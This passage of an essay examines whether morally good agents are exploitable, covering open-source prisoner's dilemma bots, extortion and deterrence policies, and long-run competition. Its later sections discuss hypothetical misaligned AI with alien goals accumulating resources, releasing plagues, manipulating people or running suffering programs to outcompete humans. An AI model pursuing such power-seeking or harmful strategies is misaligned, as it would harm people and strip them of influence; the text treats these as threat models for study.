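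FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste, because FairBot could have defected and taken 5 points. They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with PrudentBot and would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. For the second proof, PrudentBot may also assume that arithmetic is consistent. It needs this assumption to show, for example, that FairBot will never find a proof that DefectBot cooperates.

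CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and another PrudentBot both pass both tests. The table shows each row program's score against each column program.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| **DefectBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
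| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

Barasz and colleagues also prove that PrudentBot needs some test of this kind. In the family of programs they study, a program that chooses its move based only on how its opponent will treat it cannot both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot.

They do not claim that real-world agents would cooperate in this way. Such agents can rarely exchange source code with perfect reliability, and the proofs might take far too long to find. Later work has eased the second problem. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* develops a version of FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a certain length. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) includes a program that uses no proofs. With a small probability it cooperates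 immediately, and otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its move. Two such programs do not simulate each other forever, because eventually one of the simulated players cooperates without running a simulation. If that probability is 5%, DefectBot can exploit the program in one encounter out of twenty on average.

### Is PrudentBot moral?

PrudentBot is never exploited, but it exploits unconditional cooperators, in the sense defined in the opening section. If the doctor were CooperateBot, PrudentBot would exploit her just as her neighbour does.

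Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot by arguing that it is often fine to defect against something whose behaviour does not depend on yours. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus. Suppose you have a cold and would rather stay at home than go out and infect your friends. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, you are in a prisoner's dilemma with a virus that always cooperates, but nobody thinks you should cooperate in return by going out and spreading it.

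The example works because we don't care what happens to viruses. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that if you cared about them as much as about your friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. When CooperateBot stands for a person, an agent that counts both payoffs equally will cooperate, because that gives a total of 6 rather than 5. A Kantian or a contractualist would also object to defecting, because the person has done nothing to deserve it.

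A defender of PrudentBot could reply that unconditional cooperators help exploiters. In a population where everyone plays either tit for tat or unconditional cooperation over 200 rounds, all players score 600, so unconditional cooperators can become more common by chance. A newcomer who always defects scores 204 against tit for tat and 1,000 against unconditional cooperators. Once unconditional cooperators make up about half the population, the newcomer averages more than 600, and defection starts to spread. Players like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator would prevent this by keeping unconditional cooperators rare.

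This is a reason to want fewer unconditional cooperators, but it does not show that a good agent may exploit them. The agent could instead warn them about defectors or help punish anyone who cheats them. The doctor's friends should tell her to stop paying her neighbour. It would be perverse for them to teach her that lesson by each asking her for $1,000.

A good agent can be safe without being like PrudentBot. FairBot is equally unexploitable in this game and does not harm CooperateBot. It scores 2 points fewer than PrudentBot in the table, but a kind agent would not want those points, because gaining them would make a harmless agent lose 3.

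FairBot is an incomplete model of a morally perfect agent. It defects against anyone whose cooperation it cannot prove, including people who would help if they could or whose intentions are hard to read. It also defects against DefectBot in a single round, where an agent that counts both payoffs equally would cooperate, as we saw at the start of this section. FairBot suits a good agent better when a reputation for refusing defectors would encourage others to cooperate, or when a defector's winnings have little moral value.

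### Single encounters and unequal power

Tit for tat protects an agent only if the game goes on. When both players know which round is the last, a selfish player will defect in it because he can't be punished afterwards. Knowing this, he has no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

A relationship that looks likely to end has a similar effect. Axelrod mentions that when a manufacturer is close to bankruptcy, even its best customers start refusing to pay, claiming that the goods were late or faulty. People who used to treat a good agent well may therefore begin to exploit it when it is in serious trouble. If the doctor's neighbour hears that the clinic will close next month, he has no reason to pay back what he owes, even if he always has before.

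Reputation can help with single encounters, since the next person may have heard how the agent treated the last one. The agent can also ask for payment in advance or use a contract. But if strangers cannot learn anything about each other and will never meet again, a kind agent has to decide whether to risk a loss, and sometimes it will, because the stranger may really need help.

Retaliation also deters exploitation only if it hurts the opponent. In the standard game, he gets 3 points from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection, so he loses 2 points a round if the agent stops cooperating. Suppose he is more powerful and gets 2.9 points even when both defect, perhaps because he has many other people to deal with. Constant defection against tit for tat is then worth 5 + 2.9*w*/(1 − *w*) to him, and he will prefer cooperation only if *w* is above about 0.95. If he gets 3 points or more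 from mutual defection, he has no selfish reason to cooperate.

Axelrod describes a stable hierarchy in which everyone bullies those below them. The bully defects in every other round and never cooperates again if the other player defects even once. This earns the bully an average of 4 points a round. The weaker player averages 1.5 if he always cooperates, but would get only 1 a round in the long run if he defected, so he keeps cooperating if future rounds matter enough to him. A kind agent at the bottom does no worse than a selfish one would. Neither can escape without allies who also refuse to cooperate with the bully, or an authority that can punish him.

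## Threats against what a good agent cares about

A threat can target anything the other person cares about, whereas a bully in a repeated game can only lower the other player's score. A kind agent cares about many things, so it can be threatened in many ways.

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on preventing harmful threats, gives an example in which Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice can press a button that wipes out all of Bob's money but costs her $500. She threatens to press it unless he pays her $1,000. If Bob is sure she will carry out the threat, paying saves him $9,000. Even if he has doubts, paying is better for him as long as he thinks the chance that she will press the button is above 10%.

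Now suppose that the button destroys a stranger's $10,000 instead, and Alice still demands $1,000 from Bob. A selfish Bob won't pay to protect a stranger's money. Alice can predict this, so she has no reason to threaten him. But a saintly Bob minds the stranger's loss as much as his own, so he is no better off than when his own money was at stake, and he may well pay.

Bob is exploitable here because he is good, since a selfish man with the same abilities would have lost nothing. Bob also has more to defend, because he can hide his own savings but not everyone else's, and Alice can target whichever stranger is easiest to hurt.

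How much Bob loses by his own standard depends on what Alice does with the money. If he cares about her finances as much as anyone's, paying her merely moves $1,000 from one person to another. For simplicity, suppose she wastes whatever she gets, so he counts each payment as a loss of $1,000.

Kindness also brings some protection. Other people care about the stranger too, including his family and the police, and Alice has more to fear if they retaliate together. If she threatened a miser's gold, probably only the miser would retaliate. Alice will also find it harder to extort a group. If she makes the same demand of ten kind people, each may refuse in the hope that another will give in, and each may worry that she will press the button anyway because someone else refused. Her threat is therefore less likely to work, although the stranger loses everything if all ten refuse and she carries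 it out.

### Paying once and paying always

Suppose Bob pays and Alice comes back a month later. He again compares $1,000 with $10,000 and pays. After ten payments he has given her $10,000, as much as she first threatened to destroy, and she can still press the button.

Each payment looks right if Bob ignores its effect on later demands. Suppose each payment has a 90% chance of leading to another demand, which he will also pay. If he pays once, he will make 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 payments on average, for a total of $10,000. If the chance is above 90%, he would lose less by refusing at the start, even if Alice then presses the button.

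Refusing works even better if Alice knows in advance that Bob will refuse. She would lose $500 by carrying out her threat and gain nothing, so she has no reason to make it. Being known to pay attracts threats, but Bob loses nothing from a reputation for refusing as long as everyone believes it and cares about their own losses.

This policy should not cover every demand that comes with an "or else". Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) distinguishes threats from warnings. Suppose I say that I will do something unless you do as I ask. This is a threat if doing it would be worse for both of us, and a warning if it would be worse only for you. A bank that tells Bob it will repossess his house if he stops paying his mortgage is warning him. It wants its money back and will take the house whether or not he has a reputation for refusing to give in.

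Some cases are harder to classify. A law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency looks like extortion to someone who would never otherwise help, yet nearly everyone gains from having it. An extortioner can also do harm by offering someone else a reward. *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) describes an extortioner who demands a fee from one player and makes a binding promise to pay another player to act in a way that hurts her if she refuses. For example, a man might demand $1,000 from a doctor and promise that, if she refuses, he will pay her landlord $5,000 to rent the clinic's building to a casino. He never mentions punishment, and if she refuses he has to spend $5,000 for no benefit. But the doctor has the same reason to pay as if he had threatened to break her windows.

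### Giving in some of the time

Refusing every threat is a harsh policy if Alice makes one anyway, perhaps because she has not heard of the policy. Mikhail Samin, in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, proposes giving in at random, just rarely enough that Alice does not gain by threatening. The idea comes from a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which applies it to the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide $10 and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. A player who thinks an even split is fair can accept an offer of $4 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer keeps $6 if the offer is accepted, so he averages slightly less than the $5 he would get by offering an even split.

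The same method works for Alice's threat. Suppose that she always presses the button when Bob refuses, and let *p* be the chance that he pays. On average she gains 1,000*p* − 500(1 − *p*) dollars, so she doesn't profit from threatening him if *p* is at most 1/3. In general, if a threatener demands *d* and loses *c* by carrying out the threat, Bob can pay with probability up to *c*/(*c* + *d*) without making the threat profitable on average. If Alice's loss stays at $500, he can pay a demand for $100 up to five times in six, but a demand for $5,000 only up to one time in eleven.

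If a threat comes anyway, paying one time in three costs Bob (1/3 × $1,000) + (2/3 × $10,000) = $7,000 on average. That is $6,000 more than paying every time but $3,000 less than never paying, and it gives Alice no more reason to threaten him than never paying would.

To calculate a safe probability of giving in, Bob must know Alice's costs. If carrying out a threat gives her a fearsome reputation worth $400, her net cost is only $100, and the safe probability falls from one in three to one in eleven. If she never carries out her threats, a refusal costs her nothing, so any chance of payment makes threatening him worthwhile. Samin advises someone who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs not to give in at all.

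Bob also has to keep Alice from gaining by repeating her demand. If he makes a new random choice each time, and she presses the button only after three refusals, the chance that he pays at some point is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. He therefore needs a single decision that covers every repetition of the same threat, though this might also commit him to ignoring a real change in circumstances.

Kidnapping shows how strict the policy may have to be. Suppose that a gang demands $1,000,000 and loses $50,000 in expenses whenever a family or government refuses. The highest safe probability of paying is then 50,000/1,050,000, or slightly under 5%, so the target could hardly ever pay. It would also be difficult to tell a hostage's parents that the ransom was refused because of a random draw. A flat rule against paying is easier to explain and less likely to raise suspicions of favouritism.

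The United States has a public policy of never paying ransoms to terrorists. *Factors of extortion scenarios* uses it to show how a public announcement can make refusal more credible, since the government will lose face if it pays. But the policy may fail even if the government always keeps to it. If the kidnappers cannot tell their victims' nationalities in advance, and half the victims come from countries that always pay, they will collect half the time. That is far above 5%, so the kidnappings continue and only the hostages from the country that refuses go unransomed.

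A fair test of whether refusing to pay ransoms works would have to compare how often each country's citizens are kidnapped, allowing for how many of them live in dangerous places and for ransoms that governments or families pay in secret. It would also have to include what happens to hostages whose governments refuse, because a kind government cares about them as well as the people it hopes to protect.

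### A retaliation too wrong to intend

Bob might do better by threatening Alice in return. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, he also has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If she is certain that he will press it in response, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500. Bob can then safely pay with a probability of up to 2,500/3,500, or about 71%.

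But once Alice has pressed her button, pressing his will not bring back the stranger's money. If Bob cares about Alice as well as himself, he would be destroying another $3,000 for nothing unless it made her less likely to threaten someone else. If she carried out another threat, it would destroy $10,500 in all, so retaliating is worth the $3,000 if it lowers the chance of that happening by more than about 29 percentage points.

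The difficult cases are those in which retaliation would do more harm than good, all things considered. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation whose rival may attack it with nuclear weapons. The nation can prevent the attack only by threatening to retaliate, and spies would probably find out if it were bluffing. If the attack came, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might even destroy the human race. Kavka calls this a Special Deterrent Situation. An agent is in one if it correctly and reasonably believes four things:

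- It probably has to intend to harm innocent people, on condition that the offence takes place, in order to prevent a terrible and unjust offence.
- This intention would very likely prevent the offence.
- The harm of retaliation would be very large, and roughly equal to or smaller than that of the offence.
- If the offence took place, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Kavka assumes that when an enormous and unjust harm is at stake, an agent should do whatever is expected to have the best results, as long as this carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. Forming the intention to retaliate meets this condition, because the nation will probably never have to act on it. So it is right to form the intention, though it would be wrong to carry it out.

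This contradicts a principle that most people take for granted, that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. If I intend to kill my neighbour the next time he insults me, I am not innocent just because he stays polite. Kavka replies that deterrent intentions are unusual, because the nation wants to have the intention only to prevent the occasion for acting on it, and may have no desire to retaliate.

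Even if the intention is right, a good agent may be unable to form it. Kavka argues as follows:

1. In a Special Deterrent Situation, the agent knows that it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.
2. A morally good agent treats conclusive moral reasons as conclusive reasons for what it does.
3. A rational agent's intentions agree with its own view of the reasons for and against acting.
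4. So an agent that is both rational and morally good cannot intend to retaliate, even on the condition that the offence takes place.

A perfectly good agent can tell itself that it will retaliate, but it knows that when the time comes it will see decisive reasons not to. Kavka calls it "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". A vengeful agent can sincerely intend to retaliate, because it would do so however much that harmed others. If the argument is sound, a vengeful nation can deter an attack that a perfectly good one would suffer.

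Kavka's third paradox is that the good agent should try to corrupt itself. It could try to re-educate itself to value revenge above the lives of innocent people. By the same reasoning, a leader who already has these vicious attitudes should avoid becoming a better person while the danger lasts.

Kavka answers the objection that it seems more sensible for an agent to bluff than to corrupt itself. He says the agent can bluff while it tries to change itself, and that when the disaster is bad enough, even a small increase in the chance of preventing it is worth the effort. He then compares three people. One refuses to corrupt himself and lets the disaster happen, one succeeds in corrupting himself, and one tries his best but fails because his virtue goes too deep. Kavka thinks we tend to admire the third most, although he is the only one who fails at what he set out to do.

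Kavka's argument is the strongest support in the theory of threats for the claim that moral perfection is self-defeating, but it applies to very few cases. Kavka expects real Special Deterrent Situations to be rare, since bluffing usually has some chance of working. An agent may also be able to keep its own values by leaving retaliation to a machine or to someone known to be vengeful, though it still accepts a risk of causing a massacre. And people who think that morality forbids ever intending a massacre will say that a good nation should not form the intention, so its inability to do so is not a defect.

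### Can a useful intention make the act right?

In a 1984 paper on deterrence, David Gauthier, whose constrained maximisers appeared in the previous section, denied that it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to do so once deterrence had failed. On his view, a rational nation could intend to retaliate without deceiving itself, because it would expect retaliation to be rational.

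David Lewis replied to Gauthier in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984). Gauthier writes about rationality and Kavka mostly about morality, but Lewis points out that the two problems merge when an agent's aims are good and so urgent that it would be wrong to pursue them irrationally. He sides with Kavka, arguing that forming an intention to retaliate and later retaliating are two different acts, so the first can be right even if the second is wrong.

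Lewis applies the same reasoning to people. A missile officer who has formed such an intention in order to protect his country has done the right thing, and he is also now ready to massacre people who had no say in the attack. Lewis sees no need for a single verdict on him. This is a sensible way to judge an officer, but it would be odd to call him morally perfect.

Lewis also thinks the paradox has nothing to do with the nuclear deterrence the United States practised. The paradox can fail to arise in many ways. For example, retaliation might serve some real purpose, or uncertainty about what a country would do might be enough to deter an attack.

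Gauthier later changed his theory. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) gives the example of two farmers, you and me, who will each do better if we harvest together. My crops are ready next week and yours a week later. You will help me only if you expect me to help you in return. But I am about to sell my farm and retire to Florida, so once you have helped me, I gain nothing by keeping my word. If you are a good judge of sincerity and I know that I would break my promise, I cannot convince you that I will help, and we both harvest alone.

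Gauthier concludes that it can be rational to keep such a promise even when breaking it would benefit me more at the time. His test is whether keeping it leaves me better off than if I had never made it. Suppose your help is worth $500 to me and helping you costs me $200. Keeping my promise leaves me $300 ahead, so it passes the test. Keeping a foolish promise to meet you on the morning of an important job interview would fail it.

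A failed threat does not pass this test. If Bob threatens to press his button and Alice presses hers anyway, carrying out the threat leaves him $1,000 worse off than if he had never made it. MacIntosh (2013) likewise says that both assurances and retaliatory threats are supposedly rational on Gauthier's 1984 theory, but only assurances are rational on his 1994 theory.

The later theory suits a good agent better. People can rely on the agent's promises, which it has moral reasons to keep anyway, but they need not fear pointless revenge. The agent therefore still cannot deter an attacker who knows that retaliation would achieve only revenge.

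### Threat-fulfillers and threat-ignorers

Parfit imagines people who cannot hide their intentions and who never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. Someone in this world would benefit from becoming a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats even when this hurts him. Others would believe his threats, so he could demand the largest share of everything or even make them his slaves.

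The remedy is to become a threat-ignorer, someone who ignores threats even when she knows that doing so will be worse for her. A threat-fulfiller who can tell that she is a threat-ignorer won't threaten her, because he would have to carry out his threat and would gain nothing.

Parfit tests the idea with two people on a desert island. You force me to work for you by repeatedly threatening to blow up the island with a bomb. I make myself a threat-ignorer, you see that I have changed, and my slavery ends. Then one day you forget that I ignore threats and demand the coconut I have just picked. I refuse, and you blow us both up.

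Parfit thinks it was rational for me to become a threat-ignorer, because I was very likely to gain my freedom at a small risk. But he does not think it was rational to die over a coconut. Like Lewis, he holds that good reasons for acquiring a disposition need not be good reasons for each act that comes from it.

The islander risks his own life, or at least not the life of anyone he is trying to protect, whereas a saintly Bob who ignores threats risks strangers' savings. He may still be right to ignore them. Suppose that if people know he pays, he will face twenty demands in his lifetime and lose $20,000. Suppose also that if people know he doesn't pay, he will face only one demand, from someone who has forgotten this or never heard it, and a stranger will lose $10,000. By his own standard, ignoring threats is better unless at least two are carried out.

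Parfit's discussion of consequentialism supports this choice. He argues that if everyone were a pure do-gooder, always trying to bring about the best outcome, the results might be worse than if people had other motives. He does not count this against consequentialism, because under that theory people should have whichever motives lead to the best results. Consequentialism can therefore require Bob to stop being someone who always weighs each threat on its merits.

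If someone threatens Bob anyway, however, his refusal will make the outcome worse, and according to act consequentialism he will be acting wrongly. He was right to acquire the disposition to refuse, but he does not remain morally perfect if he acts on it when paying would have been better. If enough people hear about his refusal, though, it may prevent enough other threats to be the best thing he can do.

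### Racing to commit

Bob can become hard to threaten without changing his character or values. He could put his money in a trust that pays only hospital bills, so that he has nothing to give Alice however sorry he feels for the stranger.

Alice can also make commitments, for example by connecting her button to a timer that only a payment will stop. The table shows what happens if she makes only threats she has bound herself to carry out.

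| | Bob is free to pay | Bob cannot pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice is bound to press if he refuses** | Bob pays Alice $1,000 | Alice loses $500 and the stranger loses $10,000 |
| **Alice is not bound** | No threat | No threat |

Alice does better not to bind herself if she knows that Bob cannot pay, and Bob does better to remain free to pay if he knows that she is already bound. So each has a reason to commit first. The worst result comes when both commit before learning what the other has done. If Alice has to guess, she does better to bind herself if she thinks the chance that Bob is already bound is below two in three. She is risking $500, whereas Bob is risking $10,000 of someone else's money, so a kind Bob may be more reluctant than she is to try to commit first.

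Hurrying can also lead Bob to bind himself before he has thought about which demands are threats and which are warnings, or before he learns that a payment would save a thousand lives. He can reduce this risk by binding himself only against demands for money from people who would gain nothing by carrying out their threats, but a more complicated commitment takes longer to write and is harder for Alice to check.

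Samin expects intelligent agents to avoid such races. He thinks an agent does not need to commit first, because it can respond to any threat in whatever way would have left nobody a reason to make it. The timer would therefore make no difference to Bob. A reader of Samin's post objects that Alice can reason in the same way. Bob wants to ignore her commitment so that she will not make it, and she wants to ignore his policy so that he will abandon it. The target needs some other advantage, such as cooperation among people who might be threatened, and other circumstances may favour the threatener.

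Even if Alice and Bob could predict each other perfectly, it would be unclear who would give in. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, she might foresee his refusal and leave him alone, or he might pay because he foresees that she would carry out her threat. The essay also reports an argument that the worse predictor may have the advantage, because he can commit to a choice and count on the better predictor to take it into account. If so, a good agent that understands exploiters perfectly may be easier to threaten than one that does not understand them at all.

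A good agent can also prepare for threats without racing to commit first. It can agree with others to punish people who make threats, or make itself so useful that people would lose more than they gain by threatening it. If Alice expects to earn $1,500 from future trade with Bob and would lose all of it by threatening him, she has no reason to demand $1,000, even if she is certain that he will pay. Being useful protects Bob only from people who want to trade with him.

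### Changing what a threat can achieve

How much a threatener can get also depends on the rules people use for dividing gains. One rule starts from what each side could do to the other if negotiations broke down, and splits the benefit of avoiding this equally. In the original example, Alice would then press her button, which would cost her $500 and Bob $10,000. Avoiding this saves $10,500 in total, so each should end up $5,250 better off than if she pressed it. Bob would have to pay Alice $4,750 because she built a button.

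The pseudonymous writer Diffractor warns in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* that such rules reward people for inventing worse and worse ways to hurt each other, even if nobody ever uses them. Diffractor proposes counting only the fallbacks that each side would choose if no deal were possible. Alice would not spend $500 without getting something in return, so the fallback is that nothing happens, and Bob owes her nothing.

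Diffractor presents this idea as unfinished. There may be several such fallbacks with no principled way to choose between them, and it is unclear how to apply the idea to more than two parties. A reader adds that the idea gives people a reason to change their preferences before they bargain. Alice could teach herself to enjoy pressing the button, and pressing it would then count as something she would do anyway.

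Surrogate goals are meant to protect what an agent cares about even when someone carries out a threat. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* discusses an agent that adds a new goal to draw threats away from its existing ones. For example, Bob might start to mind the burning of a certain pile of green paper hats as much as a stranger's loss of $10,000. If the hats are slightly easier to destroy than the stranger's savings, Alice will threaten the hats. If Bob refuses her demand and she burns them, no stranger is harmed.

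Redirecting Alice's threats from strangers to hats could greatly reduce the losses. If Bob pays one time in three, a threat against a stranger costs $7,000 on average, of which about $6,667 is the stranger's loss. If she threatens hats instead, only the average payment of about $333 remains. But Bob has to keep paying to save hats about as often as he would pay to save strangers. If he starts refusing every time because they are only hats, Alice will go back to threatening people. He must also not make hats so easy to destroy that threats become profitable again, because the less it costs Alice to carry out a threat, the less often he can safely pay.

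A morally perfect agent would have trouble adopting the new goal. Really caring about a pile of paper hats as much as a person's life savings is a moral mistake, and Bob would have to make it on purpose, much as Kavka's good agent has to corrupt itself. He could instead promise to respond to threats against the hats as if he cared about them, while knowing that they are worthless. This keeps his values intact, but Alice has to believe that he will give up real money to save the hats.

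Center on Long-Term Risk points out that the threatener might see through a pretended change of goal or mistake a real one for a trick. In either case, she would threaten Bob's original goal instead of the hats. If the change was real, Bob still cares about strangers and can respond as he would have before, so the change has not helped him but has not made things worse.

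## Whether good agents lose influence over time

A good agent can deal with every exploiter and threat and still lose influence because others grow faster. Suppose the doctor has stopped paying her neighbour, and she and a rival each own a clinic worth $100,000 that grows by 10% a year. The rival reinvests everything, while the doctor spends 5% of what she has at the end of each year on patients who cannot pay. After 14 years he has about $380,000 and she has about $185,000, or 49% as much. After 45 years she has a tenth as much.

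The rival has outgrown the doctor without exploiting her. He has taken nothing from her, and by year 14 she has chosen to spend $104,000 on free treatment.

She may also grow more slowly because she turns down profitable acts. Suppose she refuses to sell patients tests they do not need, so her clinic grows by 8% a year instead of 10%. This alone would leave her with half her rival's wealth after about 38 years. If she also keeps up the free treatment, she would reach that point in ten years.

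Whether this matters by her own standard depends on what the rival does with his lead. If he runs a decent clinic on the other side of town, his growth helps patients. But if the town's only hospital comes up for sale, he can outbid her, and if he then doubles its prices, her earlier generosity will have left later patients much worse off. The same applies to anything in fixed supply, such as land, political office or, for people considering the very distant future, stars.

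### Copying the strategy that works

The doctor could instead reinvest everything for 14 years, which would give her $380,000 to spend on treatment. On her present plan, she will have spent $104,000 by then and have $185,000 left, a total of $289,000. So if treatment costs no more in year 14 than in year 1, waiting helps more people, though it doesn't help those who needed treatment in year 3 and have since died.

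The AI researcher Paul Christiano applies this idea to the long-run future in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He supposes that AI systems with goals people do not share control 1% of the world's resources, and that people control the other 99%. People might then hope to end up with about 99% of the influence over the future. This depends on the assumption in his title, that for any strategy such an AI could use to gain long-run influence, a group of people with similar resources has a matching strategy that would gain them about as much. People do not yet know what they want in the long run, so their influence has to be flexible enough for them to decide later what to do with it.

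If an AI that wants only to make paperclips gets rich by trading shares, another AI can trade in the same way and donate the profits to a hospital. The second AI can find good trades by the same methods, without spying on the first. Because resources help with almost any final goal, the two AIs may act alike until they start spending.

The term "strategy stealing" comes from mathematics. In noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a strategy that guarantees a win. If one existed, the first player could make any move, pretend to be the second player, and use the strategy herself, because having an extra mark on the board never hurts her.

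Christiano's argument about shares relies on a different result, from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. Taylor considers games in which players divide a fixed total and the rules treat everyone alike. Suppose 25 of 100 players are exploiters who work together. The 75 good players can form three teams of 25, each of which independently uses the exploiters' strategy. Because the rules treat the four teams alike, each can expect a quarter of the total, so the good players can expect three quarters.

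This only works for a majority. In another of Taylor's games, everyone picks a number and only those who choose the most popular one share the prize. If there are 100 numbers and a majority secretly agrees on one at random, each other player has a one in a hundred chance of guessing it. A few good agents among many exploiters could therefore end up with almost nothing. Even a majority may get less than its share. A reader of Taylor's post points out that in some games a group with slightly under two thirds of the players cannot secure more than half the total.

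Taylor also notes that the players need to know what their opponents are doing, and that real strategies depend on circumstances. If a rival gets rich by digging up gold on his land, the doctor cannot copy him by digging up her car park. She would have to copy his general method, perhaps by looking for whatever is most valuable on her own land. It is not obvious how she could work out that method from what he does.

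### How copying can fail

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may not be able to give a powerful AI the goals they want it to have. If every very capable AI ended up with the goal of making paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for people who like paperclips. Similarly, it may be easier to build a company that pursues quarterly profits than one that pursues patients' health, because profits are easier to measure.

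Good agents may also have weaknesses that others lack. People need to stay alive, both because they want to and because their AI relies on them to learn what they value. An AI that cares only about paperclips could release a plague without losing anything it cares about. It could also leave people alive and try to change their minds, which might be easier if its ideology is simple and theirs is subtle. Threats are another possible weakness, since a small group could threaten to destroy the world unless it got half of everything, and the majority would have no comparable threat to make.

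Christiano thinks the most obvious failure historically has been that each generation gives way to one with different values. This worries him less, because later generations may be wiser and he would have wanted earlier generations to make room for him.

The last failure on Christiano's list is the doctor's problem. Suppose people hold 99% of resources and spend a tenth of them on influencing the future, while an AI holds 1% and spends it all. People then spend 9.9% of the total and the AI spends 1%, so the AI gets about 9% of the influence. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage, which is right if people set their tenth aside and let it grow. If the doctor puts $50,000 into a fund that grows as fast as her rival's clinic and never withdraws from it, the fund will always be worth half as much as the clinic. If she instead spends 5% of everything she has each year, her wealth falls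 to half the clinic's value after 14 years and to about 8% after 50. A good agent that wants to meet present needs and still have influence later should therefore spend from one fund and leave another to grow.

Wei Dai replies to Christiano in the comments that even a one-time loss could be very large if people would wish, on reflection, that they had cared more about the long run. Wei Dai also doubts that an AI can keep up with ruthless rivals while its users make the important decisions. Christiano answers that if people expect a rival's resources to be more useful than their own, their AI would serve them best by pursuing the same kind of resources. Wei Dai objects that knowing the rival's resources are more useful may not help. Someone playing chess against a superhuman program may see that the program is getting into better positions, but can do little except let another program choose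 every move.

Some strategies are too wrong for a good agent to copy. Wei Dai suggests that the best way for an AI to gain resources might be to run huge numbers of programs that suffer, and that it might choose this method to prevent good agents from copying it. Christiano is not sure that an AI could do this deliberately. But if the method worked, an agent with side-constraints against causing such suffering would fall behind, and an act consequentialist could copy it only if the later good outweighed the suffering. Christiano accepts that strong scruples about how to acquire resources probably break the assumption, unless the majority agrees to stop anyone who lacks them.

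He concludes that strategy stealing is not strictly possible, but that the assumption is close enough to true for people to act as if it held and then examine each failure separately. His readers were less confident. In a poll on how likely this was to be right, 12 of the 23 respondents said 28% or less. They were not a random sample, but many of them had thought about the question.

In practice, a large majority can stop a minority from doing harm instead of copying it. If 99 clinics want honest prices and one does not, the 99 can ask for a law against overcharging, and the doctor's 8% growth will no longer put her at a disadvantage.

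### Reaching the stars first

In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012), Carl Shulman considers the most extreme case of growing first and giving later. Two civilisations start colonising an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people with rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians will be almost exactly as competitive, because they can also expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies, and only then start producing happiness. Altruists who care about the far future thus have as much reason to expand first as anyone else.

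The main extra burden on the Eudaimonians is that their spacecraft must carry instructions to do something good at the end. The craft already need vast stores of data for navigation and manufacturing, so Shulman suggests that the instructions might add one part in a billion to their memory and slow them down by one part in a trillion. At that rate, when the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Collisions and differences in the distance between stars would matter far more than this delay.

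Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies are moving out of reach, and both civilisations would run out of galaxies they could get to before this tiny handicap made much difference. If space were unlimited, the faster civilisation would eventually get far enough ahead to surround the slower one and take nearly everything.

The Locusts might burn whole solar systems to travel slightly faster. Shulman replies that the Eudaimonians would do the same at first, wherever they gained more than they lost by it. As the reachable universe filled up, there would be less left to race for, and they could stop. Even if they burned everything on the way, much could survive, because about half the volume of a sphere lies in the outermost fifth of its radius.

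One reader agrees that this would work but says it takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answers that programming self-control into a spacecraft is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Copies of the program could also check each other for errors, so its goals would be much less likely to mutate than an animal's genes. Another reader objects that the Eudaimonians must be able to defend what they take, or they will spend everything on weapons.

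The argument works for agents that can wait. An agent that thinks we owe help to people alive now cannot delay all of that help for billions of years, however many happy people there will be at the end. But it could send out the spacecraft and keep enough resources at home to help people now.

### Can goodness compete?

In a July 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates several questions that people often confuse:

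- Can human workers compete with advanced AI? Carlsmith thinks that in the long run they cannot. But human values might still direct the work, as parents who hire a security guard decide what he protects.
- Is it harder to make an AI pursue good goals than other goals? This is the technical problem that Christiano puts first on his list.
- Will competition make everyone worse off? In an arms race, for example, both sides would rather have fewer weapons. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful here, because all sides gain if they can make an agreement and keep it.
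- Do good values have disadvantages that would remain even if we solved these other problems? He considers this the hardest version.

His main example is a "locust-like" value system, which prizes growth and consumption for their own sake. On reaching a new galaxy, a locust might burn all of it to get to the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maker would rather turn the galaxy into paperclips, so it and a good agent could both gain by agreeing not to burn galaxies. The locust has no interest in such an agreement, because it likes burning galaxies. A good agent also can't shame it into cooperating by setting an example.

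This challenges Shulman's reply. The Eudaimonians can match the Locusts' speed only by burning resources they hoped to use, so how much they have left depends on how much speed they gain by burning them. Carlsmith does not claim to know this amount, because the physics of colonising space determines it.

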